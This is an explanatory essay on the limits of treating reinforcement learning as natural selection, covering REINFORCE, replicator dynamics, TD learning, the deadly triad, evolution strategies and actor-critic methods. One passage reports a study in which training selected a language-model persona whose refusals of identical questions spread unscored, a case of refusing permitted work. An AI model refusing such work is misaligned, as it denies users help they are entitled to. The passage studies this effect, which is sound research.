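# Value functions, temporal-difference learning and planning as limits of the selection analogy for reinforcement learning

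## Reinforcement learning described as selection

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from a single number, the reward, that it receives after it acts. No one shows it the right action, so it tries different ones and comes to do more of those that brought more reward. Described this way, the process sounds like natural selection, in which organisms vary and the traits of those that leave more offspring spread. Psychologists drew the comparison long ago, and AI researchers still reason with it when they say that training "selects for" whatever behaviour earned reward.

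Many learning agents do more than try actions and keep what worked. Some learn from the difference between successive predictions of reward (the TD error), some train their behaviour on the estimates of a learned critic, and some plan by working out what an action would lead to before taking it. Whether these methods count as selection depends on what the word means, and people who use it often don't define it precisely. The claim that reinforcement learning is a form of selection therefore first needs to be stated precisely enough that a mechanism could fail to fit it.

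### The law of effect and its descendants

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes with food in view outside. A cat could get out by an action such as clawing a string or pushing a bar. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) report that escape times almost always fell with practice, for example from 300 seconds to six or seven.

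Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, derived the law of effect from such results. When an animal makes several responses to one situation, those that soon bring satisfaction become more firmly tied to that situation and so more likely to recur in it. Those that bring discomfort become less firmly tied to it. Thorndike held that an animal in difficulty responds with whatever its nature and history supply, and that relief then strengthens the response that happened to work. He denied that the difficulty itself helps the animal invent a way out. He also knew that delay weakens the effect. If turning a button opened the door only after 500 seconds, a cat would almost certainly never form the habit of turning it.

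B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviourist of the next generation, made the parallel with evolution explicit. *Selection by consequences* (Skinner, 1984; first printed in 1981) treats natural selection, operant conditioning (learning in which the events that follow a response strengthen it) and the evolution of cultures as three cases of one kind of causation. Skinner held that such causation occurs only in living things and in machines that living things make, so it could also occur in learning programs.

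Skinner had less to say about where responses come from, and a pigeon experiment exposed the gap. In 1948 he had given hungry pigeons food every 15 seconds whatever they did, and nearly every bird developed a stereotyped routine. He thought food had happened to arrive during some movement and strengthened it. In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure with 12-second intervals and recorded each bird's behaviour second by second. Early in the interval, some birds turned in circles and others flapped their wings. Just before the food came, they all ended up pecking, and the pattern was much the same whether or not the food depended on a peck. Accidental strengthening is a poor explanation for different pigeons converging on one response. Staddon and Simmelhag compared crediting selection here to breeding white mice for twenty generations without selecting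 for colour and then attributing their white coats to "accidental selection".

Their remedy was to divide learning into two sets of principles. Principles of behavioural variation cover what originates behaviour, such as experience of similar situations or responses typical of the species. They described variation as "the organized production of novelty", not mere randomness. Principles of reinforcement cover selection, which they took to be purely eliminative, so that reinforcement removes the behaviours that do worse and creates nothing. They conceded that this is closer to a definition than a finding, and the division does not depend on it. An observer sees only that one behaviour comes to predominate, which strengthening could produce as well as elimination. Staddon later concluded in *Behavior—Evolution Parallels* that reinforcement can act only on the behaviours that variation produces.

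### States, policies and a maze with two rooms

Sutton and Barto recount that in 1961 Donald Michie described MENACE, an early machine that learned by the law of effect. It played noughts and crosses and was made of matchboxes, one for each position. Each box held coloured beads, with one colour for each possible move. Michie drew a bead at random, made the matching move, and after the game added beads to the boxes used or removed some, depending on the result. The beads in each box are a small population in which the colours of winning moves become more common.

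The modern vocabulary fits the matchboxes closely. A state is the situation as the agent perceives it, here the position on the board. An action is something the agent can do in that state. A policy, written π, is the rule, usually probabilistic, for picking an action in each state. In MENACE, it is the mix of colours in each box. The return, G, is the total reward after a given moment, sometimes with later rewards discounted, or counted for less.

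Sutton and Barto call reinforcement learning selectional because it tries alternatives and compares their consequences, and associative because it links what it finds to particular states. A learner like MENACE therefore runs many small selections, one in each box. Natural selection, as commonly understood, is selectional but not associative.

The rest of the discussion uses a small maze as an example. Its four rewards match those of a maze in which Sutton and Barto compare ways a rat might choose its turns. From the start, Left leads to room A and Right leads to room B. In room A, action 1 gives a reward of 4 and action 2 gives 0. In room B, action 1 gives 3 and action 2 gives 2. The episode ends after that action. The best course is Left, then action 1.

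V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return if it takes action a in that state and follows its policy afterwards. An agent that chooses each action with equal probability in every state has V(A) = 2 and V(B) = 2.5. Going through a door gives no reward, so Q(start, Left) is 2, Q(start, Right) is 2.5, and V(start) is 2.25. The advantage of an action, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. For Left it is −0.25. These are exact averages, easy to compute because the maze is tiny. An agent in a larger world has to estimate them, and "value function" below means that learned estimate.

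### One update of REINFORCE

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest policy gradient. Policy gradients are methods that raise the probability of sampled actions in proportion to the return or advantage that followed. REINFORCE needs no value function. The agent keeps a numerical preference h(s,a) for each action in each state and turns preferences into probabilities by the softmax rule:

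π(a|s) = exp(h(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(h(s,b))

It plays an episode to the end. Then, for each action it took, it changes its preferences by

Δh = α · G · ∇ ln π(a|s)

Here α is a small step size, G is the return from that action onwards, and the gradient term is the direction that makes the same action more probable. For a softmax, this direction has components 1 − π(a|s) for the action taken and −π(b|s) for every other action b in that state.

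Suppose all preferences start at zero, α is 0.1, and the agent goes Left, picks action 1 and collects 4. The preference for Left rises by 0.1 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the preference for Right falls by 0.2. This raises the probability of Left from 0.5 to about 0.60. The probability of action 1 in room A also rises to about 0.60, by the same calculation. Preferences in room B do not change, because the agent did not go there.

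Had it gone Left and picked action 2, the return would have been 0 and nothing would have changed. A trip Right would have raised the preference for Right by 0.15 or 0.1. So no outcome in this maze directly punishes the action that led to it. Left loses ground only when Right gains, much as a type that reproduces steadily can still shrink as a share of a population whose other members reproduce faster. (Staddon and Simmelhag's question, whether reinforcement strengthens or eliminates, has no separate answer here. The probabilities sum to one, so it does both.)

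The preference for Left changes by an average of (0.2 + 0 − 0.15 − 0.1)/4 = −0.0125 over the four equally likely episodes. The lucky episode above changed it by +0.2, which is sixteen times as large and in the wrong direction.

### From the policy gradient to the replicator equation

Evolutionary theorists describe selection among types with the replicator equation, in which a type's share of a population grows in proportion to its fitness minus the average fitness. The equation can be applied to a learner by treating the probability of an action as a population share. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the population-policy equivalence and traces it to work by Bloembergen and colleagues in 2015.

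Take a single state and write p(a) for π(a|s). Averaging the REINFORCE update over the actions the agent might have sampled gives

dh(a)/dt = p(a)[Q(a) − V]

The right-hand side already has the replicator form, but the left-hand side is a preference rather than a probability. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) points out that the plain gradient resembles the replicator equation but is not identical to it.

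The natural gradient closes the gap. A plain gradient measures the length of a step by how far the preferences move, and the natural gradient measures it by how far the action probabilities move. To get it, one multiplies the plain gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F, which for a softmax is diag(p) − ppᵀ. The plain gradient equals F times the list of Q-values. So F cancels, and what remains is dh(a)/dt = Q(a), give or take a constant added to every preference, which the softmax ignores. Now a softmax probability changes at the rate

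dp(a)/dt = p(a)[dh(a)/dt − Σ_b p(b) dh(b)/dt]

Put Q in for dh/dt. The sum becomes the policy's average of Q, which is V, and the result is

dp(a)/dt = p(a)[Q(a) − V]

This is the replicator equation, with Q as fitness and V as average fitness. For problems with several states, *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) gives the step-by-step version. Each update multiplies an action's probability by a factor that grows with the action's advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

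Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) show in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that the plain gradient puts an extra factor of p(a) in the probability updates, so an action that has become rare recovers slowly even once it is the best one. They illustrate this with matching pennies, a game in which the learner wins by showing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time the opponent switches, the plain learner hardly ever plays tails, so it adapts slowly. When the researchers added a third action that always loses, the plain learner's shortfall against the best fixed action grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while a replicator-type learner's shortfall stayed constant.

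The match with the replicator equation is exact only for the expected update, with very small steps and a separate preference for each action in each state. A neural network shares its weights across states, so training in one state can change what it does in another. For a large network under ordinary policy-gradient training, the replicator equation is only a good first model.

Selection can still describe reinforcement learning in a language model well when the variants already exist. Barzdukas and colleagues trained the small model Gemma 3 1B to answer about half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses questions labelled B. Bob does the reverse, and the questions under the two labels are identical. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on the A questions alone, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer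 as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on B questions. Alice's refusals became more common along with her correct answers, although the training never scored them. Because the researchers built both policies for the experiment, it shows that reinforcement learning can act as selection among existing variants, but not how often it does.

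### What selection does in the maze

Under the uniform policy the replicator equation gives these starting rates:

| State | Action | What follows | Q | V of the state | dp/dt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Left | room A | 2 | 2.25 | −0.125 |
| Start | Right | room B | 2.5 | 2.25 | +0.125 |
| Room A | 1 | pays 4 | 4 | 2 | +1 |
| Room A | 2 | pays 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Room B | 1 | pays 3 | 3 | 2.5 | +0.25 |
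| Room B | 2 | pays 2 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.25 |

Selection at first makes the agent less likely to choose Left, even though Left leads to the largest reward. The scoring is correct, because an agent that chooses the wrong action on half its visits to room A does worse on average by going Left. Meanwhile, action 1 becomes more likely in room A, and once V(A) exceeds V(B), the advantage of Left becomes positive. The agent eventually goes Left and receives the reward of 4.

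The size of the detour depends on how rarely the agent initially chooses action 1 in room A. If all three states follow the equation at the same speed from a uniform start, the probability of Left only falls to about 0.49. If the agent begins by choosing action 1 in room A one time in twenty, the probability of Left falls to about 0.21 before it recovers. A learner that has to sample its experience does even worse, because it can't improve in room A when it doesn't go there. An agent that knew the maze and could plan would go Left from the start.

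### Four marks of pure selection

These pieces supply a yardstick. Call a process pure selection if it has four marks:

1. It actually tries its variants.
2. Each variant's score comes from that variant's own realised consequences.
3. Retention follows the score.
4. The score does not guide new variation.

The list is strict so that departures from it are easy to see. This report checks which of the four items each later mechanism keeps, from the TD error to learned critics and planning.

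REINFORCE in the maze fairly clearly has the first three marks. It takes actions, waits for the payoff, and shifts probability accordingly. It has the second mark because the 4 did follow from going Left on that occasion, although it also depended on a lucky choice in room A. Evolutionary methods in computing assign credit less precisely. They score a whole policy by its results and so, as Sutton and Barto note, give credit even to moves that never occurred.

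The fourth mark is harder to apply, because scores do affect what REINFORCE tries next. It draws its next action from the altered policy, just as new mutants in biology arise among the offspring of whatever survived, and both are effects of retention. Scores would guide variation only if they, or estimates of them, were used to find untried variants. The mark does not require variation to be random, as the pecking pigeons show. The two-room maze has no new variation, because all six actions are present from the start and the replicator equation only changes their shares. An action with zero probability stays at zero, however high its score would have been.

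## How temporal-difference learning gives credit before the outcome arrives

REINFORCE can't learn from an episode until it ends, because its update requires the return. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates after every step, using the difference between the agent's current estimate of the return and its estimate one step earlier. An action can therefore gain or lose strength before the episode has produced any reward, which is unusual for a selection process.

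### The TD(0) update

Take a fixed policy and the task of estimating V(s) for it. The patient approach, which Sutton and Barto call a Monte Carlo method, waits for the end of the episode and then moves the estimate part of the way toward the return that followed:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

TD(0), the simplest TD method, replaces G with something the agent has one step later:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

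Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, α is again the step size, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the discount on later rewards. The quantity in square brackets is the TD error. It is positive when a step went better than the agent's estimates implied and negative when it went worse. (Neuroscientists have found a similar signal in dopamine cells, which a later section covers.)

The target r + γV(s′) makes sense because the return from s is the next reward plus the discounted return from s′. If V(s′) were exactly right, the target would be right on average. But V(s′) is usually an estimate, and early in training a bad one. Updating one estimate toward another is called bootstrapping. It works because the last state before the episode ends has no successor, so its target is the actual reward alone. Once the estimate for that state is good, the state before it has a good target,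 and so on backwards. Sutton and Barto report proofs that TD(0) converges to the true values of any fixed policy if the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state and shrinks its step size on a suitable schedule.

In their example, a driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip home. Rain at the car raises the predicted total to 40 minutes, a clear highway lowers it to 35, a slow truck raises it to 40 again, and the trip ends up taking 43. A Monte Carlo learner waits until the trip ends, then corrects every prediction toward 43. A TD learner corrects each prediction toward the next one as soon as the next one is available. The two methods can therefore move the same prediction in opposite directions. Monte Carlo raises the prediction of 40 made at the car toward 43, while TD lowers it toward 35.

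The TD errors are +10, −5, +5, +3 and 0. They add up to 13, which is how far the first prediction was from the actual outcome. This holds for undiscounted returns as long as the estimates don't change during the episode. TD(0) splits the total error into pieces and uses each piece to correct only the prediction just before it.

### An episode that earned nothing

A TD learner starts in the two-room maze with a step size of 0.5, no discounting and all values at zero. In episode 1 it goes Left and picks action 1, which gives a reward of 4. In episode 2 it goes Left and picks action 2, which gives a reward of 0.

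| Episode | Step | Reward | Value of next state | Value of present state | TD error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | V(start) = 0 |
| 1 | Action 1 | 4 | 0 (end) | 0 | +4 | V(A) = 2 |
| 2 | Left | 0 | 2 | 0 | +2 | V(start) = 1 |
| 2 | Action 2 | 0 | 0 (end) | 2 | −2 | V(A) = 1 |

The same TD errors can train the policy if they replace G in the REINFORCE update, with the policy's step size still at 0.1. In episode 1, Left gets no credit for the reward of 4, because the agent still valued room A at 0 when it entered. Episode 2 earns no reward, but the preference for Left still rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which raises its probability from 0.5 to about 0.55.

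A learner that compared the second episode's total return with the previous return of 4 would have got a difference of −4 and weakened both Left and action 2. Plain REINFORCE, as before, would have changed nothing. The TD learner strengthens Left because it led to a room with a high estimated value, and weakens action 2 because the return then fell short of that estimate.

The credit to Left may be undeserved. Under the 50–50 policy, the true values are 2 for room A and 2.25 for the start, so an agent with exact estimates would get a TD error of −0.25 after going Left, which is Left's advantage. The +2 appeared because the agent's estimate for the start was still 0. A good visit to room B would have given Right a similar boost on the next trip. Later updates correct such errors, but until then the policy learns from an estimate that may be wrong.

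A defender of the selection analogy could fairly reply that Left received its own realised score one episode late, since going Left did lead to 4 in episode 1. On this reading, TD learning keeps the second mark of pure selection, that each variant's score comes from its own consequences, and only applies the score later.

That reply fails in another of Sutton and Barto's examples. Suppose that someone observes eight episodes. One starts in state A, moves to state B with no reward, and ends with no reward. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1. The estimated value of B is ¾, because six of the eight visits to B led to a reward of 1. Monte Carlo gives A a value of 0, because no reward followed the only visit to A. TD(0), run repeatedly on the same eight episodes until its estimates settle, gives A a value of ¾, because A led to B and B has a value of ¾. This value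 comes entirely from what happened after other visits to B, and an action that led to A would get credit because of it.

If the future depends only on the present state, ¾ is also the better forecast, although 0 fits the observed returns from A perfectly. TD(0) here computes the value that would be correct if the observed frequencies of transitions and rewards were the true ones. This is probably a large part of why it often learns faster than the Monte Carlo method. In a test on a random walk along five states, Sutton and Barto found smaller errors with TD(0) than with Monte Carlo, averaged over 100 runs. They also say that nobody has proved that TD(0) learns faster in general.

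Temporal-difference learning therefore lacks the second mark of selection, because part of an action's score comes from other trials. The learner still tries its actions and retains them according to their scores.

### Credit for moves that were never made

Whole-policy selection has the opposite fault of giving credit to moves that never occurred. Sutton and Barto explain how this happens using the example of a noughts-and-crosses player facing an imperfect opponent.

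An evolutionary method treats a policy as a complete list of moves, one for every position. It holds each list fixed for many games, counts the wins, then keeps the lists that win most and varies them. The win rate is an unbiased estimate of how good a list is. But a single game passes through only a few positions, and a win counts in favor of the whole list, including its moves for positions that never came up. The method doesn't use information about which states the player passed through or which move was decisive. Alice's refusals spread through the language model in the same way.

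The TD player instead keeps a table that estimates the chance of winning from each position. Values start at 1 for three Xs in a row, 0 for a loss or a draw, and 0.5 for everything else. To move, the player looks up the positions it could produce and usually picks the one with the highest value, which is called a greedy move. Now and then it picks another at random. After each greedy move, it shifts the value of the earlier position a fraction of the way toward the value of the later one, which is TD(0) with reward left out. If the player opens well and then blunders, the position just before the loss loses value first. The opening loses value only if later games keep going the same way.

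The table converges to the player's true chances of winning with best play if the opponent is fixed and the step sizes shrink properly. The player also learns to set traps several moves deep for a shortsighted opponent, although it has no model of the opponent and looks no further ahead than its own next move.

Sutton and Barto conclude that evolutionary methods on their own are not especially well suited to reinforcement learning problems. But they allow that evolutionary methods and value learning both search the space of policies, and that value learning mainly makes use of information that arises during play. TD learning does not, in general, improve a score. This is a problem for the reading a defender of the selection analogy could give, that TD learning is selection with better credit assignment, because such a method should at least keep track of some score.

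### Why TD learning does not climb a score

In a single state with fixed payoffs, selection never lowers average fitness. If we multiply both sides of the replicator equation by Q(a) and sum over actions, we find that average fitness V changes at the rate Σ p(a)[Q(a) − V]². This is the variance of fitness, which is never negative.

For TD(0) no such quantity exists, even in the maze. Under the 50–50 policy, the average changes per episode (with small steps) are

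ΔV(start) = α[½V(A) + ½V(B) − V(start)]

ΔV(A) = ½α[2 − V(A)]

These updates are not the gradient of any objective. If they were, the effect of V(A) on the change in V(start) would equal the effect of V(start) on the change in V(A), because the order in which partial derivatives are taken doesn't matter. The first effect is α/2 and the second is 0. The updates still converge here, because the estimate for room A converges regardless of the estimate for the start, and the estimate for the start then converges too.

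Convergence gets harder when a network replaces the table. Write v̂(s,w) for the value that a network with weights w gives to state s. The TD update becomes

w ← w + α[r + γv̂(s′,w) − v̂(s,w)]∇v̂(s,w)

This update follows only part of the gradient of the squared TD error, because changing w also changes the target through γv̂(s′,w), and the update ignores that effect. Sutton and Barto therefore call it a semi-gradient method. Including the missing part gives the residual-gradient method, which does descend a real objective and converges more robustly, but learns more slowly and can settle on worse values. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, two states have true values of 1 and 0. The residual-gradient method assigns them ¾ and ¼, while the semi-gradient method gets both right.

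Ignoring the target's movement can be harmless, or it can make the values grow without limit. For example, a network with a single weight w might give one state the value w and the next state the value 2w, with no reward for the step between them. If w starts at 10, the discount γ is near 1 and the step size α is 0.1, the TD error is almost 10, so w rises to almost 11. The next state's value is then almost 22, the error is about 11, and w rises to about 12.1. Each repetition multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1), which is more than 1 whenever γ is above 0.5.

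An agent that learned from its whole path would also learn from the step out of the second state, which would normally bring w back down. w keeps growing only if the transition into the second state keeps recurring in the data without the others. This can happen in off-policy training, where the agent estimates the values of one policy using experience from a different policy.

Leemon Baird's counterexample, as Sutton and Barto present it, has seven states and two actions. One action leads to any of six "upper" states with equal probability, and the other always leads to the seventh state. The policy that generates the data picks the first action with probability 6/7, while the policy being evaluated always picks the second. The discount is 0.99, and every reward is zero, so every true value is zero. The learner uses eight weights to estimate these values. Its estimates for the upper states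 are 2w₁ + w₈, 2w₂ + w₈ and so on up to 2w₆ + w₈, and its estimate for the seventh state is w₇ + 2w₈. Setting all the weights to zero would therefore make every estimate correct.

If w₇ instead starts at 10 and every other weight at 1, the upper states have estimated values of 3 and the seventh has 12. Since the policy under evaluation always goes to the seventh state, the target is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88 everywhere. The TD error is +8.88 in an upper state and only −0.12 in the seventh. Every correction to an upper state raises the shared weight w₈, which counts double in the seventh state and so raises the target again. The weights grow without limit for any positive step size, even if each update averages over all outcomes to remove randomness. Updating the states as often as the evaluated policy would visit them stops the divergence.

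Value estimates can become unstable when an agent combines function approximation (estimating values with shared weights rather than a table), bootstrapping and off-policy training, which Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad. An agent that uses only two of these can avoid the instability. For example, TD(0), which bootstraps, converges when it trains on on-policy data and its estimate is linear in its weights. In continuing tasks, however, its final mean squared error can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest possible, or 100 times when the discount γ is 0.99.

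The lack of an objective that TD learning steadily improves does not by itself separate it from selection. Biological selection need not steadily improve anything either when the fitness of a type depends on how common the others are, as in populations that cycle like rock, paper and scissors. Baird's example is stronger evidence of a difference, because every reward in it is zero. REINFORCE would leave its policy unchanged, since every return is also zero. The TD learner's estimates still grow without bound, and a policy that learned from them would be learning from values that no reward had produced.

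### Evolutionary search and TD learning on the same tasks

If TD learning uses information that whole-policy selection throws away, it should learn faster, and if it depends on its own estimates, it should sometimes go wrong where selection does not. Researchers have tested both predictions, but the most careful comparisons discussed here date from the 2000s and use very small networks.

Whiteson and Stone (2006), in *Evolutionary Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared NEAT, an evolutionary method, with Q-learning, a TD method, on two tasks. In mountain car, an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gather the speed to climb another, and each time step subtracts 1 point from the score. In server job scheduling, a server decides which waiting job to process next. NEAT breeds neural networks by crossover and mutation, changing their wiring as well as their weights.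 Q-learning learns Q(s,a) and bootstraps from the next action with the highest estimated value. Each run of NEAT had 100 generations of 10,000 episodes. For Q-learning, they tried 24 configurations per task and reported the best.

Q-learning improved much faster than NEAT at the very start of the scheduling task, but in both tasks it soon levelled off while NEAT kept improving. A hybrid, in which NEAT evolved the networks and Q-learning then trained them, learned faster than NEAT alone in mountain car and finished with a clearly better score in scheduling. The best version of the hybrid averaged −9,723 in scheduling, compared with −15,502 for random choices and −7,819 for a computationally intensive optimiser that had a model of the system.

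Q-learning, a TD method, did as well as the hybrid when Whiteson and Stone started it from one of the evolved networks and cut its learning rate quickly. It had done worse before because of its hand-designed networks. With a linear representation of values, another TD method, Sarsa, scored −52.02 in mountain car, practically the same as the best hybrid's −52.75, and needed far fewer episodes.

In *Critical factors in the empirical performance of temporal difference and evolutionary methods*, Whiteson, Taylor and Stone (2009) studied what determines which kind of method performs better. They compared NEAT, an evolutionary method, with Sarsa, a temporal-difference method that bootstraps from the action the agent actually takes next. They tested both on mountain car and on keepaway, a simulated football game in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents. They then added or removed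 sensor noise and randomness.

| Task | Sarsa (TD) | NEAT (evolution) | Faster learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, random starts | near the optimum after about 3,000 episodes | catches up after about 40,000 | Sarsa |
| Mountain car, fixed start | same final level as NEAT | catches up after about 2,000 | Sarsa |
| Mountain car, noisy sensors | worse final policies | better final policies | Sarsa, except at high noise |
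| Keepaway, standard | keeps the ball 12.5 seconds | 14.1 seconds | Sarsa |
| Keepaway, no sensor noise | 17.7 seconds | 15.7 seconds | Sarsa |
| Keepaway, no randomness at all | 35 seconds | 205 seconds | NEAT |

Randomness slows evolution because one lucky episode can make a bad policy look good. In mountain car with random starts, NEAT did best when it averaged 50 episodes for each network, whereas one episode was enough with a fixed start. Randomness affects TD learning less because each transition contributes a small correction, and luck averages out over many transitions.

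Sensor noise hurts TD learning because bootstrapping needs a state to mean the same thing each time the agent meets it. If the agent in the maze cannot tell rooms A and B apart, it has a single value for "a room", and the TD error after Left is the same as the TD error after Right. One-step TD learning then cannot learn which door is better. Whole-policy selection still can, because it compares scores for whole episodes, and an agent that always picks action 1 gets 4 by going Left and 3 by going Right.

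The last row of the table is harder to explain, because NEAT held the ball almost six times as long as Sarsa, even though keepaway without noise should suit Sarsa well. Whiteson and colleagues think that quick, exact scoring helped NEAT more than clear sensors helped Sarsa. That may be right, but they ran NEAT only 5 times and Sarsa 20 times in keepaway, and different settings or a different way of representing values might have changed the gap.

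Older studies that they survey fit the same pattern. Evolution did well at balancing a pole on a cart, a task that has no randomness in most versions. In backgammon, which uses dice, Paul Darwen estimated that evolution would need 50 million games to find good nonlinear strategies, while TD learning found them in 1.5 million.

Taylor, Whiteson and Stone (2007) used the keepaway results to give tentative advice in *Temporal Difference and Policy Search Methods for Reinforcement Learning*. Evolution is likely to excel when a task has no randomness, and TD learning may do better when the task is random but the agent can see its full state. If the task is random and the agent sees its state poorly, TD learning is likely to be faster, but evolution is likely to end up with better performance. They also argued that the standard keepaway result challenges Sutton and Barto's low opinion of evolutionary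 methods, and that interpretation seems fair.

Recent comparisons mostly use evolution strategies, which suit large networks better. The method keeps one set of weights θ, makes n copies with random noise εᵢ of size σ added, runs each copy through a full episode to get its total reward Fᵢ, and moves θ toward the noise that scored well:

θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

An evolution strategy tries every variant and scores each by its own results, but it blends the variants instead of keeping the winners. *Benchmarking MOEAs for solving continuous multi-objective RL problems* (2025) repeats the 2017 claim by Salimans and colleagues that evolution strategies cope with delayed rewards and extremely long episodes, and need neither discounting nor a value function. However, each episode yields only a single number. According to *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement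 Learning* (2025), gradient-based methods can get more information from each sample, but evolution strategies can also train models that have no gradient.

Martínez, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining*, compared evolution strategies with DQN, which is Q-learning with a deep network. In the video game Breakout, DQN reached about 30 points from screen images. Evolution strategies stalled near 1.5 points, or near 4 when given the game's memory contents instead of images. In the much simpler Flappy Bird, evolution strategies found a stable policy quickly. DQN ended higher but took many more steps, and its performance sometimes collapsed, often without recovering. Martínez and colleagues suggest overestimated Q-values as one possible cause. DQN also combines all three parts of the deadly triad, but they did not test whether that caused the collapses.

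Results on simulated walking robots were mixed. PPO, a policy-gradient method that also learns a value function, solved the task for one robot 20 times as fast as evolution strategies did. It failed to converge on two others, while evolution strategies solved one and made partial progress on the other. PPO is a standard choice for such robots, so the failures may be due more to its settings in this study than to the method.

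Starting PPO from weights trained with evolution strategies didn't speed it up. Evolution had trained only the policy, so PPO still had to learn its value function from scratch. Combining evolution and reinforcement learning more closely has worked better. In *EvoRL* (2025), a hybrid of evolutionary search and the TD method TD3 used computing time more efficiently than TD3 alone.

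## The critic's estimate in the place of fitness

PPO gained nothing from evolved weights because it also needed a value function, which evolution had not supplied. Actor-critic methods like PPO train two parts: the actor, a policy that chooses actions, and the critic, a value function whose estimates determine which of those actions become more probable. These estimates can be wrong. An evolution strategy uses the reward itself instead.

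### One actor-critic step

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the two-part design to a 1983 system by Barto and colleagues that learned to balance a pole. The simplest version repeats four operations:

1. In state s, the actor draws an action a from its policy. The agent receives a reward r and arrives in state s′.
2. The agent computes the TD error from the critic's estimates: δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).
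3. The critic changes its estimate: V(s) ← V(s) + α_c δ.
4. The actor changes its preferences by α_a δ ∇ ln π(a|s), which is the REINFORCE update with δ in place of the return.

The learner that strengthened Left on a trip that earned nothing was an actor-critic of this kind.

Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, divides the critic in two. A fixed critic, set by evolution in animals, determines the immediate rewarding effect of each input. An adaptive critic learns to predict how much of this reward is still to come. The actor receives a single number based on both, the "effective reinforcement", and only has to favour actions that immediately score well on it. If the predictions are good, favouring these actions also serves the agent's long-term interest.

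The critic removes much of the noise from the actor's updates. In the two-room maze, single REINFORCE updates to the preference for Left ranged from +0.2 to −0.15, with an average of −0.0125. Suppose the actor keeps the same step size of 0.1 but uses a critic with exact values for the 50–50 policy. Going Left gives a TD error of 2 − 2.25 = −0.25, which lowers the preference for Left by 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.0125. Going Right gives a TD error of +0.25, which also lowers the preference for Left by 0.0125. Every trip therefore produces exactly the average update, whatever happens later in the room.

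The drawback of using the critic's estimate is bias, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. An inaccurate critic can push the actor in the wrong direction on average, and more trips don't cancel the error unless they also improve the critic.

### The replicator equation with an estimate in it

To see which errors do harm, average the actor's update under the natural gradient, as before. Write Q̂(s,a) for the expected value of r + γV̂(s′) after action a, where V̂ is the critic's estimate. The probability of the action then changes at the rate

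dp(a)/dt = p(a)[Q̂(s,a) − Σ_b p(b)Q̂(s,b)]

This is the replicator equation with the critic's estimate in place of fitness. The estimate for the present state drops out because it adds the same amount to every action. The critic can therefore overvalue both rooms by 10 without affecting the choice of door, as long as it gets the difference between them right. After the two training episodes described earlier, the critic's estimates were 1 for room A and 0 for room B, which the agent had not yet visited. With these estimates, the probability of Left grows at a rate of 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, while the correct rate is −0.125.

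*Policy Evaluation and Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Markov Regime-Switching Systems* (2026) also concludes, for a class of continuous-time systems, that an exact critic is sufficient but not necessary for an unbiased update.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics*, derive this equation for a version of PPO with a neural network as its critic. At each update, the actor picks the policy that maximizes the average estimated Q-value minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The solution multiplies each action's probability by exp(εQ̂), where ε is the step size, and rescales the results to sum to one. As the steps shrink and the network becomes infinitely wide, the update turns into the equation above. Zhang and colleagues note that this equation has the form of replicator dynamics, but is true replicator dynamics only if the critic's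 estimates equal the true Q-values.

They also prove a bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one, averaged over a training time T:

average shortfall ≤ ζ/T + 4κ × (average error of the critic)

Here ζ measures how far the initial policy is from the best one, and κ is large if the best policy often visits states that get little weight in the measure of the critic's error. Longer training removes the first term, but the second shrinks only if the critic improves. Zhang and colleagues show that the critic can improve, but they need strong assumptions about the environment, a critic that learns much faster than the actor, and a procedure that resets the critic when its weights drift too far.

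A replicator update doesn't have to use a critic. *Survival of the Fittest* (Paul and Deshmukh, 2024) multiplies each action's probability by the average return of the sampled episodes that included it, then rescales the probabilities. Each action's score comes only from episodes in which the agent took that action, whereas a TD critic's estimate can also draw on other episodes.

The critic also makes retaining an action depend less on trying it. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an actor that uses the critic's current estimates to adjust its policy in every state after each step. An action can therefore gain probability while the agent is in another state, taking a different action. Variation stays closer to the biological pattern. The agents get a bonus for keeping their choices varied, which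 adds a term to the replicator equation that Geng and colleagues compare to mutation. This term depends only on the current probabilities, not on scores. Unlike mutation, however, it cannot bring back an action whose probability is exactly zero.

### Why learning seemed to follow a different formula

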